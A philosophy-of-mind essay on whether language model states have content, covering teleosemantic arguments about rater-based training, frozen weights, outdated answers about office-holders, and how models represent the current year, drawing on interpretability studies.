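A 2025 version of the paper gives a simplified example of post-training in which developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. An answer's success then depends on how things are as well as on which words usually go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on these preferences favours internal states that carry information about the world, because those states help the model produce true answers.

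A model can meet this condition and still make many mistakes, just as a frog's cells can have the function of indicating prey and still often fire at other things. The condition is that training favoured the state because it carried the information. The argument therefore applies only to subjects where the ratings emphasised accuracy, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in a note. If no rater ever saw an answer about a certain hamlet, the model's state for that hamlet can have such a function only as part of more general machinery that the ratings did favour, perhaps for recalling where places are.

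Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as training on ratings determined whether a language model has content, since pretraining gives models most of their abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate matters. Quite simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without having such states. A late stage of training might add little to what a model can do and still change what counts as a mistake for it.

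They accept a surprising consequence of this reply. Suppose one model goes through pretraining and post-training, while another goes through only pretraining and, by coincidence, ends up with exactly the same weights. The two would answer every question identically. But any state that gets its content from the ratings in the first model would lack that content in the second. They reach the same verdict on Swamp LLM, the accidental duplicate with no training at all, and readers who found that verdict hard to accept will find this one no easier.

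### The facts, or what the raters believe

Raters can only compare an answer with what they already believe or can look up. Suppose most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They will prefer the answer "Sydney", and training will make the model more likely to give it. The relevant state in the model then misrepresents if its function is to indicate Australia's capital, but works correctly if its function is to indicate what the raters believe.

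For a frozen model, this choice matters more as time passes, because more of its answers go out of date. An answer that was correct during training still matches what the raters believed then, even if the facts have since changed. If the function of the model's states is to match those beliefs, the states never become wrong by going out of date.

The comparison with the frog suggests that the model tracks the raters' beliefs rather than the facts. A frog goes hungry if it catches something that only looks like food, but a model gets the same reward for an answer that only looks true as it would for a true one. Whenever the facts and the raters' beliefs differ, the reward depends on the beliefs.

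On the other side, the raters' beliefs usually agree with one another because of the facts. Mistakes about capitals vary from person to person, so a state that carried information about one rater's mistakes would get few rewards from the others, while a state that carried information about the capitals would get rewards from nearly all of them. Carrying information about the capitals therefore explains most of the rewards, and the occasional reward for "Sydney" is more like a meal that a frog gets by luck. This explanation is weaker where most raters make the same mistake.

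The answer also depends on what training favoured. If it strengthened general machinery for recalling capitals, it did so because that machinery was usually right about capitals, so "Sydney" is an error. If it strengthened a specific link between "capital of Australia" and "Sydney", only the raters' false belief explains why that link is there. Training probably does some of both, and teleosemantics doesn't specify which to count.

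The developers presumably wanted true answers, so appealing to their intentions would settle the matter. But then the state would get its content partly from what people meant it to do, as the line in a railway timetable does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to show that a model's states can have content without depending on such intentions. In some areas, automatic checks are a better solution. When software rewards a model because its program ran correctly, nobody's opinion of the program affects the reward.

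So the facts are the better candidate for what the model represents on subjects where raters are mostly right and make different mistakes. It is unclear whether a model misrepresents anything when it repeats a false belief that nearly everyone shared.

### A connection borrowed from other people

Cojocariu's more general objection would apply even if the raters never made a mistake. Teleosemantics became plausible through examples such as frogs, whose states developed under pressure from the same world that they represent. The frog that has the state is also the one that eats or starves. In post-training, the raters are the ones in contact with the world. They turn what they know into a judgement about a piece of text, and the model receives only a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history gets its connection to the world from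 the raters.

Cojocariu grants that real fires are among the remote causes of a model's states for fire. But he contrasts this with the coupling between a frog and a fly, where the frog's cells stop firing once the fly is gone. He thinks applying one theory to both cases hides this difference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by appealing to testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. They learned about it from other people, some of whom had learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. They argue that depending on people to acquire content is different from depending on them to interpret a state that has no content of its own.

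This reply concerns how information reaches a model, whereas Cojocariu's objection is mainly about selection, but the reply extends to selection fairly naturally. A teacher who marks a geography test also compares answers with her own beliefs, and she may give a pupil only a tick or a cross. If the pupil learns which answers get ticks, we don't conclude that his beliefs are about the teacher's opinions. And if she wrongly accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, he ends up with a false belief about Australia.

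Cojocariu could respond that the pupil has much more than ticks to rely on. He has walked around towns and looked at maps, and his capacity to form beliefs evolved over a long period in which mistakes could be fatal. Someone who has never seen uranium has at least handled other metals. A model has no first-hand experience of this kind to build on.

But it isn't clear why this difference should remove content altogether. The two conditions don't require the selecting environment to act directly on the system's own body, so Cojocariu has to add that requirement. He defends it by pointing out that all the classic examples satisfy it. But those examples are also all living things, and that doesn't show that only living things can have functions. His requirement fits better with his own view that an organism's encounters with things come before any content and make reference possible. Someone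 who accepts that view has a reason to reject Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion, but the reason doesn't come from teleosemantics.

In one of Cojocariu's examples, people settle on Mars and take along a language model trained on Earth. They soon adapt their language to a place where going outside means entering a near-vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. He calls the model "a map of Earth carried to Mars" and says that it isn't connected to the ground they stand on.

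The comparison works against Cojocariu, because a map of Earth taken to Mars still represents Earth's rivers and coastlines, even though it is useless for finding the way around a Martian settlement. The example clearly shows that the model fails to track the settlers' surroundings. Cojocariu treats this failure as evidence that the model's states were never about anything in the world, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

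### After the last update

A released model's weights no longer change, whereas a frog's descendants remain under selection. Whether the model's states keep their functions depends on how much of the past is relevant under a given theory of function.

On the historical view associated with Ruth Millikan, a thing's function comes from the history that produced it. That history can't be undone, so the functions established during training remain after the last update to a model's weights. If training favoured a state for indicating whether a certain bridge is open, the state will still have that function ten years later, and it will misrepresent the bridge if it has closed.

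A system can keep a function without keeping the ability to learn. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026) illustrates this with two systems that share an accurate map of six places. Both can work out any route, including routes the mapmaker never considered. When each receives reports on which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a new environment, one draws a new map and the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original environment could have revealed this difference. Wu applies the point to Othello-GPT, whose board states don't show that the finished network could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But a system's old map doesn't become meaningless when the system loses the ability to make new ones.

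Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 for a modern-history view, on which a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. This view handles vestigial traits well, such as the eyes of blind cave fish. The ancestors of these fish used their eyes to see, but selection stopped maintaining good eyesight once the fish lived in darkness. It seems wrong to say that what remains of those eyes still has the function of seeing and is failing at it. A model used for years without further training looks similar, because nothing has recently selected its states for what they indicate.

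Without selection, mutations build up and the eyes of cave fish degenerate, so biologists need selection to explain why other fish still see well. A stored file, however, keeps the model's states exactly as training left them, and training is still the most recent selection that helps explain them.

How we measure "recent" therefore matters. Suppose botanists grow a plant from a seed that has been frozen in the ground for ten thousand years, and the rest of its species died out soon after the seed froze. The plant's roots surely have the function of taking up water, although selection on the species ended long ago. This suggests counting generations or rounds of selection instead of years. By that measure, a frozen model's last round of training always stays recent, and Godfrey-Smith's view agrees with Millikan's. If we count years, an old model's states will eventually lose their content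 even if the model doesn't change.

Something like selection might also continue while people use a model. When a user includes a few worked examples in a prompt, the model can often pick up the task without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this is sometimes a brief optimisation that favours activations suited to the task. If the examples pair names of colours with their numerical values, success depends on the colours as well as the words. At most, such optimisation would give functions to temporary states that disappear when the task ends, and it wouldn't renew the functions of anything stored in the weights.

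Copying the weights to more servers isn't selection either, because identical copies can't do better or worse than one another. Copying does pass functions on, as ordinary reproduction does. Developers would be doing some selection if they made several compressed versions of a model and kept the one that gave the most accurate answers.

It is harder to say whether choosing which models to keep in service counts. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state must have been selected because carrying its information helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction". Keeping one model and retiring another because the first gives more accurate answers seems to fit that description. But the decision applies to the whole model, and price or speed may matter more than accuracy. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, but over many generations reproduction combines the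 same trait with many different sets of other traits, so the trait's own contribution can make a difference. A choice among three or four models can't separate the contribution of a state about one bridge from that of everything else in the weights.

Counting such decisions would also have an odd result if functions depend on recent success. Suppose a company keeps a model in service for years because most of its answers remain correct. One of the model's states indicates that a certain bridge is closed, which was true during training. Once the bridge reopens, the state leads to wrong answers and does nothing to keep the model in service. Its function would gradually lapse, as the function of the cave fish's eyes did, and with it the content that made the answers wrong. The model would give the same answer about the bridge in the first week after the reopening and in the fifth year, but only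 the earlier answer would be false. On Millikan's view, the state keeps its function and the answer is false both times.

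## An office-holder who has changed since training

Public offices are a convenient test of what happens to stored facts because records give the date of each change. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. They put the model's cutoff at September 2022. Its answer was "Wolf", but Josh Shapiro had succeeded Tom Wolf in January 2023.

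They asked six chat models 3,511 questions of this kind, about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. When an office had changed hands, many of the wrong answers did not name a former holder. Llama-2 named a former holder 355 times, but 864 times it gave a name that matched nobody in the office's recorded history. Some of those names may belong to real holders whom the records omit or spell differently. It is less obvious what is wrong with the state that produces an invented name, because that name was never right, whereas "Wolf" was right for eight years.

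### Three readings of "Wolf"

Suppose a user asks in 2024 who the governor of Pennsylvania is, without mentioning a year, and the model answers "Tom Wolf". We could describe the content of the model's state in three ways:

- On the present reading, the content is that Wolf is governor at the time of the question, which is false.
- On the training-period reading, the content is that Wolf was governor during the period the training data cover, which is true and always will be.
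- On the undated reading, the content is just that Wolf is governor, with no time included. That was true in 2022 and is false in 2024.

Philosophers disagree about whether undated contents exist. Gottlob Frege held that a sentence giving the population of the German Empire expresses a complete thought only once we add a time, such as noon on 1 January 1897. The thought is then permanently true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers agree because they think people need contents with stable truth values to reason over time. Arthur Prior pointed out that he often made himself understood with no idea of the date. In *Transient Truths*, Brogaard (2012) sides with Prior, partly because of how memory works. Someone who meets Mary in her first year at college later remembers that Mary was a first-year student when they met, usually without having stored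 a date.

A model's weights may store facts about offices in a similar way. However, Brogaard's rememberer has switched from "is" to "was", and that switch does not happen in weights that are frozen after training.

Undated content is true or false only relative to a time. A question about who the governor is today specifies one, so the answer is false on both the undated and present readings. These readings differ over the stored state, which on the undated reading is neither true nor false until a time is specified. Elbadry and colleagues asked explicitly about 2024, so "Wolf" is a wrong answer to their question even on the training-period reading, though that reading could still be right about the stored state behind the answer.

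### What each theory favours

The causal-historical theory explains why "Wolf" refers to Wolf, but not which time the claim that he is governor is about. In a printed answer, the present tense favours reading the claim as about the time of the answer, but it doesn't settle which time the model's internal state is about. An exact copy of a 2021 article from a library would still be about 2021, but a sentence that a model composes in reply to a new question isn't that kind of copy.

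Informational theories favour the training-period reading, because the weights depend on who held the office before the cutoff and not on who has held it since. Even during training, the weights matched the present imperfectly, because most of the text was already months or years old. But a state about the training period can never become false by going out of date, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to explain error. An informational theorist could reply that the state indicated the current governor while the model was learning, since for most offices the past and current holders were the same person. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the theory must now choose between two times, as it had to choose between a horse and a cow.

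Teleosemantics favours the present reading, at least for models trained on ratings. A beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others of danger. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* report Ruth Millikan's claim that even this signal is "articulate", because it happens at a time and place. The time of the slap indicates the time of the danger. Similarly, an answer that people act on when they read it helps them only if it is right about the time of the question.

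The comparison is imperfect. Beavers have slapped their tails on countless days, and only a connection with danger at the time of each slap explains why slapping kept working. Raters, however, may judge a model's answers over just a few months, when most offices keep the same holder. They would give nearly the same ratings whether the model's states had the function of indicating the current holder or the holder during those months. Pretraining helps more, because documents from 2012 and 2021 name different governors of Pennsylvania, and a model predicts both better if it can match governors to years. If training favoured machinery that does this, that machinery's function is to find the holder at whatever time is in question, so "Wolf" is an error when that time is 2024.

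### How a stated year selects an answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, looked for such mechanisms in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", which a model should complete with "Real Madrid", or with "Juventus" if the year is 2020. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover 2010 to 2020. Each prompt begins with five completed examples about other subjects.

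To find out where the model uses the year, the researchers applied attention knockouts, which stop the vectors for chosen tokens from taking up information from the year across a few neighbouring layers. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Knockouts at the subject's name lowered it most in the early to middle layers, while knockouts at the last word of the prompt lowered it from the middle layers onwards. Knockouts at the words in between made little difference. The year therefore affects the answer by two routes, one through the subject's name and one directly to the position where the model predicts the next word.

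They then used patching to examine the route through the name. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the year and copied the vector at the last token of the name from one run into the same place in the other. For example, patching Ronaldo's vector from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt should shift the model towards Real Madrid. Across their data, patching raised the score of the answer for the copied vector's year, lowered the score of the answer for the prompt's own year, and hardly changed the scores of the subject's answers for other years. A general "2010" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. So the vector seems to represent something like Ronaldo as of 2010, rather than Ronaldo with a separate date attached.

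On the direct route, information about the year reaches the last position, and the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. When Niwa and colleagues held the outputs of the network's feed-forward parts fixed at that position, almost all of this effect vanished. The two routes' effects are roughly additive and together account for 69–90% of the year's total effect. The route through the name supplies 64–75% of their combined contribution for questions about which position someone held, but only 20–46% for questions about sports teams. In the questions about positions, the person is given and the office is the answer, which is the reverse of asking who governs Pennsylvania.

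The balance may also depend on the prompt's layout. Elbadry and colleagues did similar patching on chat models, again with the year before the name. In Llama-2 and Mistral, patching at the name restored nearly all of the right answer's advantage. In Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and two Gemma models, it restored about 1% or less, while patching at the last token restored 86–100%. They attribute the difference to the extra tokens that some chat formats insert before the answer.

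These experiments show that a model can have states about a particular past year when the prompt names one. They are less informative about outdated answers, because Niwa and colleagues kept only subjects for which the model correctly gave different answers for at least two years, and then analysed only the correct answers. That suits a study of how selection works when it succeeds. But when a model names a former holder, it might be selecting the wrong year on one of the routes, or it might have no later holder to select. The facts also end in 2020, before the models' training data do, so none of the questions involves a change since training. Every prompt also names a year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines what year a model assumes when the prompt doesn't name one.

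### When the newer holder is stored too

A model can name a former holder even though its training data included the successor. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024 and compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new names. They excluded cases in which a model gave the new name too low a probability even when the question included a suitable date. In 4–10% of the remaining cases, depending on the model, the old name was more probable when the question had no date, but the new name was more probable when it had one.

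For these cases, putting a short phrase such as "In 2024:" before the plain question moved the new holder ahead of the old one 61–81% of the time. Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so only 15–42% of the time. Hossain and colleagues compared only the two holders' names, because the models often continued with something other than a name when they wrote freely.

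On the present reading, a model that stores both names would contain two incompatible claims about who is governor now. The claims don't conflict if the model stores each name with a time, or if it stores undated associations and the prompt helps to select one. These cases therefore count against the present reading of what the model stores, but not against the present reading of what it answers. If the handover came after the training data ended, the model doesn't store the successor as the holder, so adding a date to the prompt can't retrieve that fact.

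Models also give outdated answers to medical questions. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on 512 questions whose accepted answers had changed. Llama 3.3 leaned most towards the newer answers, but it scored only 7.4 points higher against them than against the old ones.

### One model, several cutoffs

The training-period reading also assumes there is one training period for the state to be about. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed that this assumption was doubtful even for the open models of the time. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023, and measured how well each model predicted them. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the date of the versions it predicted best. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each source.

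The training data for one model, RedPajamas, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023. Much of this text came from general web crawls, and even recent crawls contain many old copies. Software for removing duplicates had missed many copies that differed only slightly. The Pythia models, by contrast, best predicted the version from March 2020, the same date as the copy in their training data. The developers of that dataset had deliberately included the copy three times.

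*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and found similar complications. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped sharply from September 2023, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as 2024. These drops don't measure only missing knowledge, because declining to answer also lowers the score, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half of the questions about the middle period.

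So the weights could connect Wolf with the governorship through text from many different years, and the stored state isn't clearly about any one date. A model might instead keep some trace of when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, using made-up names for the people in them. Probes could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90% accuracy. After further training on all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 60%, which is still better than chance. But the order in which a model learns facts isn't the order in which they were true, because pretraining usually mixes documents from different years, and an article from 2012 may come after one from 2021.

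The undated reading therefore seems best for what the weights store about an office when no year is given. When a prompt names a year, the temporary state can be about that year. A plain question about who the governor is concerns the present.

### How fast an answer goes out of date

Suppose that every stored answer is right at the cutoff and that a fifth of offices change hands each year, whatever has happened before. If nobody returns to a former office, the chance that a stored answer still holds after *t* years is

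P(the stored holder is still in office) = 0.8^t.

This gives 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. Real offices change hands less regularly. Pennsylvania's constitution barred Wolf from a third consecutive term, so anyone could have predicted in 2021 that "Wolf" would be the wrong answer by the end of January 2023.

On Dretske's definition, which requires a probability of 1, the state carries information about the current holder only while we can ignore the possibility of a change. We may be able to ignore it the day after the cutoff, but not two years later. On a looser definition, a state carries information if it raises the probability enough. If we would otherwise give each of fifty politicians an equal chance of being governor, the stored name raises one politician's chance from 0.02 to 0.64 two years after the cutoff, and to 0.11 ten years after. The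 state carries steadily less information about who is governor now, but the same amount about who was governor at the cutoff.

The reference of the stored name doesn't decline either. The 0.64 is the chance that a particular person still holds a particular office, so it makes sense only if the state still stands for both. In the other 36% of cases, the answer is false because it names someone who has left office. As with "Peano", whatever fixed the reference has already happened, so a later election can't change it.

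Elbadry and colleagues use a similar formula to predict which answers have gone out of date. It gives the chance of a change after *t* years as 1 − e^(−ρt), where ρ is how often the office changed hands per year before the cutoff. A rate of 0.223 gives 0.2 after one year and 0.36 after two, as in the example. When they compared an office that had changed with one that hadn't, the formula gave the changed one a higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on the models' activations did so about 91% of the time on the same questions.

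Events after the last training text can't have affected the weights, so the activations can't track those events, even though they help to predict which offices have changed since the cutoff. Earlier text can mention term limits, planned retirements and opinion polls, and the probe did worse on facts with few dated mentions in a large collection of pretraining text. Some of the changes may also have been in the training data, because Elbadry and colleagues assigned each model a single cutoff date. If an expected successor had died the week before taking office, a model trained on earlier text would have produced the same activations.

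### Does going out of date require content?

The model's answer was true in 2022 and is false in 2024, although the model hasn't changed. This makes it tempting to conclude that the model's state is about the world, on the grounds that only something about the world can be true at one time and false at another.

One difficulty is that things without content can also go out of date, in a sense. A key becomes useless when someone changes the lock, but it doesn't become false. To rule out such cases, the argument needs the premise that the model's answer was once true. Sceptics such as Hattiangadi and Schoubye won't accept that premise, because they think a model's output is meaningless.

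Even if we grant that the answer was true, its content may not be the model's own. A 1985 encyclopedia that lists the Soviet Union as a country is out of date, and its sentences have content because its writers meant something by them and readers know the language. A model's sentence about Wolf could likewise get its content from the people who wrote the training text, or from whoever reads the answer. The fact that the sentence is out of date shows that it has some kind of content, but not whether that content comes from the model or from people.

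The model's internal states are a better place to look for content of its own, because people don't interpret them by convention, as they do an encyclopedia. If the vector for Ronaldo in Niwa and colleagues' experiment is about Ronaldo in 2010, that doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. But the evidence that it is about him in 2010 comes from patching combined with a theory of what gives a state its content, and that evidence would be equally strong if Ronaldo had never changed clubs.

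A model's ability to give different answers for different years doesn't settle the question either. Wikidata, from which all three research groups drew their questions, can also return one governor of Pennsylvania for 2012 and another for 2021. If its editors stopped updating it, it would start to go out of date, and its entries would still mean only what the editors had meant by them.

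## What year a model takes it to be

When a model answers in 2024 that Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania, "Wolf" refers to the man whom the training text called by that name, but "is" refers to the time when the question is asked. Philosophers call words such as "now", "today" and "here" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. A name keeps its referent after a model's weights freeze, but the referent of "now" keeps changing while the weights stay the same.

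### Why no date can replace "now"

In *Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1977) distinguishes two kinds of meaning for a word like "I" or "now". Its character is the rule for using it, which every competent speaker knows. For example, "I" refers to the speaker or writer, and "now" refers to the time of the context. Its content is what the rule picks out on a particular occasion, so a character is a function from contexts to contents. Two people who say "I was insulted yesterday" on different days use a sentence with the same character to express different contents. Someone who said "It is a nice day today" on Tuesday has to say "It was a nice day yesterday" to express the same content on Wednesday.

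A model that is trained once can in principle learn the rule for "now" as well as anyone, since the rule is the same every year and the training text is full of people following it. Models do make mistakes with indexicals. *Un-considering Contextual Information* (2025) gives the example of one that misinterpreted "here", said by someone in Los Angeles, and recommended Central Park and the Statue of Liberty. But even a model that never made such mistakes would need the current time to apply the rule, and its weights can't supply that.

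Kaplan thinks people can refer to the current time and place without knowing what they are. In his example, a kidnapped heiress is locked in the boot of a car with no idea of the time or where she is. When she thinks "It is quiet here now", her thought is still about that place and time.

Knowing what time it is now affects what a person can do, as Perry argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). A professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up and goes, because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain the change, since he had it all along. It would explain his leaving only if he also believed that it was now noon, and that belief again contains the indexical "now". Perry thinks any other description we put in place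 of "now" will fail in the same way.

John Perry calls beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers can agree that every sentence in their guidebook is true and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside. Similarly, a language model could store the right date for every event in its training data and have no view about what the date is now.

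Perry solves this by distinguishing what someone believes from the state they are in when they believe it. The professor believes the same thing about noon throughout the day. To go on believing it, he has to move from a state he would express as "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" and then to "the meeting has begun". These states lead him in turn to prepare, set off and apologise. Someone who doesn't notice time passing won't change states. Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in Washington Irving's story, wakes up in the belief states he fell asleep in, so most of what he now believes is false, for example that he is a young man.

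Kaplan found Rip puzzling for a different reason. If keeping a belief about "today" means switching to "yesterday" the next day, then Rip can't keep his, because he has lost count of the days. Kaplan thought this strange. In a later essay, *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, Perry holds that beliefs are remarkably easy to retain. Presumably Rip can then still believe, of the day he fell asleep, that it was nice, even though he would use the wrong words to say so. By analogy, a state that a model formed from text about 2023 might still be about 2023 even if the model expresses it in the present tense.

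### Two measures of the current year

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests in two ways whether language models have anything like a locating belief about the year. The associative task gives a model the words "In [year] there" with different years filled in, and compares the probability that the next word is in the past tense ("was", "were") with the probability that it is in the present or future ("is", "are", "will"). The tense-based year is the first one for which the present and future forms are more probable. Kaplan mentions a traditional view on which a present-tense verb contains a hidden "now". If that view is right, this task tests an indexical even though the word "now" never appears.

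In their declarative task, they ask for the year directly in ten phrasings, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and average the answers.

In the associative task, the tense-based year for 13 base models, which have been through pretraining only, differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched exactly for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, though one model then gave January 2029, five years too late.

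The method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The comparison is a little unfair to this older method, which is meant to find the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best. If a model was trained mostly on old copies of Wikipedia, a date in 2019 can be the right answer.

The year a model states has a different origin. Van Adrichem and colleagues tracked it through the training of two OLMo2 models, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish their training data. At the end of pretraining, the smaller model, with 1 billion weights, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the phrasing of the question. The larger model, with 7 billion, averaged 2016. Neither was at all confident. Both models then went through supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model trains on example answers. Afterward, both answered 2023,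 the year of their cutoff, however the researchers phrased the question.

To find out what in the fine-tuning caused this, the researchers repeated it on the smaller model with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 to nine of the ten phrasings and gave no year for the tenth. When they instead added 200 to all the years, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore seems to make the model give the same year however the question is phrased, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

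The tense-based year was in place well before this. After the first stage of pretraining, it was 2021 for the smaller model and 2022 for the larger. It rose to 2023 and 2024 respectively after a second stage on different data, and hardly changed during post-training.

The two measures also seem to depend on different parts of the network. In the larger OLMo2, the researchers found a single direction in the activations at the year's last token that controls the tense. When they copied the value along that direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, at any layer from 4 to 22, the model predicted a verb in the tense that fit the copied year. Copying along a random direction produced that tense in only 14% of cases, which is how often the two prompts called for the same tense anyway.

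To study how the model produces the stated year, they switched off parts of the network a few layers at a time. The first token of the prompt often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, and the layers that mattered changed with the wording. They had searched for a direction that controls tense but did not search for one that controls the stated year, so this is weaker evidence that no single state determines the year.

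### Trying to change both

A method for making an older model behave as though it were a later year should change both measures. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on the smaller OLMo2.

The simplest method was to write "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They tried every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the model that they had fine-tuned with such a line stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, even though the line had always given the year as 2023 during that training. The tense-based year matched the target for six of the 351 years (1.7%), because it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target was.

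They also tried fine-tuning on data with shifted years, and editing the weights directly. One edit changed the single fact that follows "The current year is", and another changed the associations between many years and verb tenses. Each cell in this table gives the stated year first and the tense-based year second:

| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2041 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year given in the system prompt | 1988 / 2022 | 2041 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
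| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2041 / 2040 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Weight edit for the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2041 / 2020 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Weight edit for verb tense | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2041 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning came close to moving both the stated year and the tense-based year to a target of 2041. With a target of 2058, it moved the tense-based year to 2050. It had almost no effect on tense when the target was in the past or two centuries ahead. The edit for verb tense brought the tense-based year within six years of each of the eight targets, but the model still stated the year as 2022 or 2023.

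Prompting gave more mixed results on nine newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The 9-billion-weight Qwen stated every target year correctly, but the year implied by its tense was right for only 1.1% of them. For the 27-billion-weight Qwen, the year implied by tense was exactly right for 53.3% of targets, which the researchers count as a failure. That seems harsh. In the 4-billion-weight Gemma, tense matched the target year more often than the stated year did, at 39.9% against 23.1%.

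### Which time "now" refers to

Before turning to a model's internal states, we can ask what "now" refers to in its answers. Philosophers have asked a similar question about recordings. If an answering machine plays "I am not here now", Kaplan takes "now" to refer to the time of playback, not recording. Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, thinks that each medium develops its own convention, so "now" refers to the time of playback on an answering machine but to the time of writing on a postcard that reads "It is beautiful here now".

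Radulescu (2025), in *On Detonating*, points out that "now" in a handwritten note can refer to either the time of reading or the time of writing. In "I'm not in right now", stuck to an office door, it refers to whenever someone reads the note. In "It's raining now, so I'm not biking to work", left on the kitchen table, it refers to the morning when the note was written. He proposes that the writer intends "now" to refer only once some condition is met, such as somebody reading the note, and that it refers to the time when that condition is met.

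A model composes its answer after the user asks, and the user reads it within seconds, so training is not like recording a message that a chat later plays back. "Now" therefore refers to the moment of use under both the postcard and the answering machine conventions. Radulescu's account needs a writer with intentions, and some philosophers deny that a model has any, but Michaelson's conventions apply whatever the speaker intends. So if a model's words mean anything, "The current year is 2023" is false when a model produces it in 2026, even if the model, like the heiress, doesn't know the time.

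This doesn't show whether any state inside the model is about the present. The model's internal "now" may refer to the training period. The tense-based year fits this well, because it falls close to the cutoff and mostly stays there when a prompt gives another year. On this view, an OLMo2 model that prefers "In 2025 there will be" is correct, because 2025 was in the future when its training text ended. The stated year fits badly, because fine-tuning can set it to 2223, a year from which there is no training text, and a line in a prompt can set it to 1900.

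If the internal "now" refers to the moment of use instead, the stated year looks like the better candidate. A well-trained model will usually state the right year if the prompt includes today's date. The tense-based year would be mistaken on this view, and telling the model the date would do little to correct it. Without the date, a model that states a year resembles a stopped clock. A stopped clock is usually wrong, but its reading is still about the present because clocks are for telling the present time. It is less clear that a model's stated year has that function. While the developers were training OLMo2, the answer "2023" was right whether its function was to give the current year or just the year that was usual in the examples.

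Perry's example of the professor gives a reason to doubt both answers. In one variation, the professor is researching indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on the board. He correctly believes that the sentence is true for him at noon. Noon comes and he stays in his chair, because accepting a sentence with "now" in it isn't the same as being in the state that gets him to the meeting. The smaller OLMo2 is in a similar position when it states that the year is 2041 and then chooses a verb that treats 2030 as the future. Choosing a verb is a small action, but a belief about the date should affect it.

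The mismatch isn't decisive by itself, though, because people have it too. In January, many of us write last year's date on forms, even though we would give the right year if asked. Nobody concludes that we don't know the year, because our belief about it guides nearly everything else we do, and the habit of writing the old date catches up within a few weeks. In the smaller OLMo2, neither measure works like that belief. The stated year guides answers to questions about the year but doesn't affect tense, and the tense-based year does the reverse. So this model seems to have no internal state that refers to the present as a locating belief does, although the word "now" in its answers still refers to the moment of use.

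### Verb tense and word statistics

A more deflationary explanation is that the tense-based year reflects a pattern the model learned from its training text, not a view about the date. People who wrote "In 1960 there" mostly went on with "was", and people who wrote "In 2030 there" mostly went on with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues provide considerable support for this explanation. They counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo2's training data. Applying the definition of the tense-based year to the raw counts gave 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second, close to the years obtained from the models themselves.

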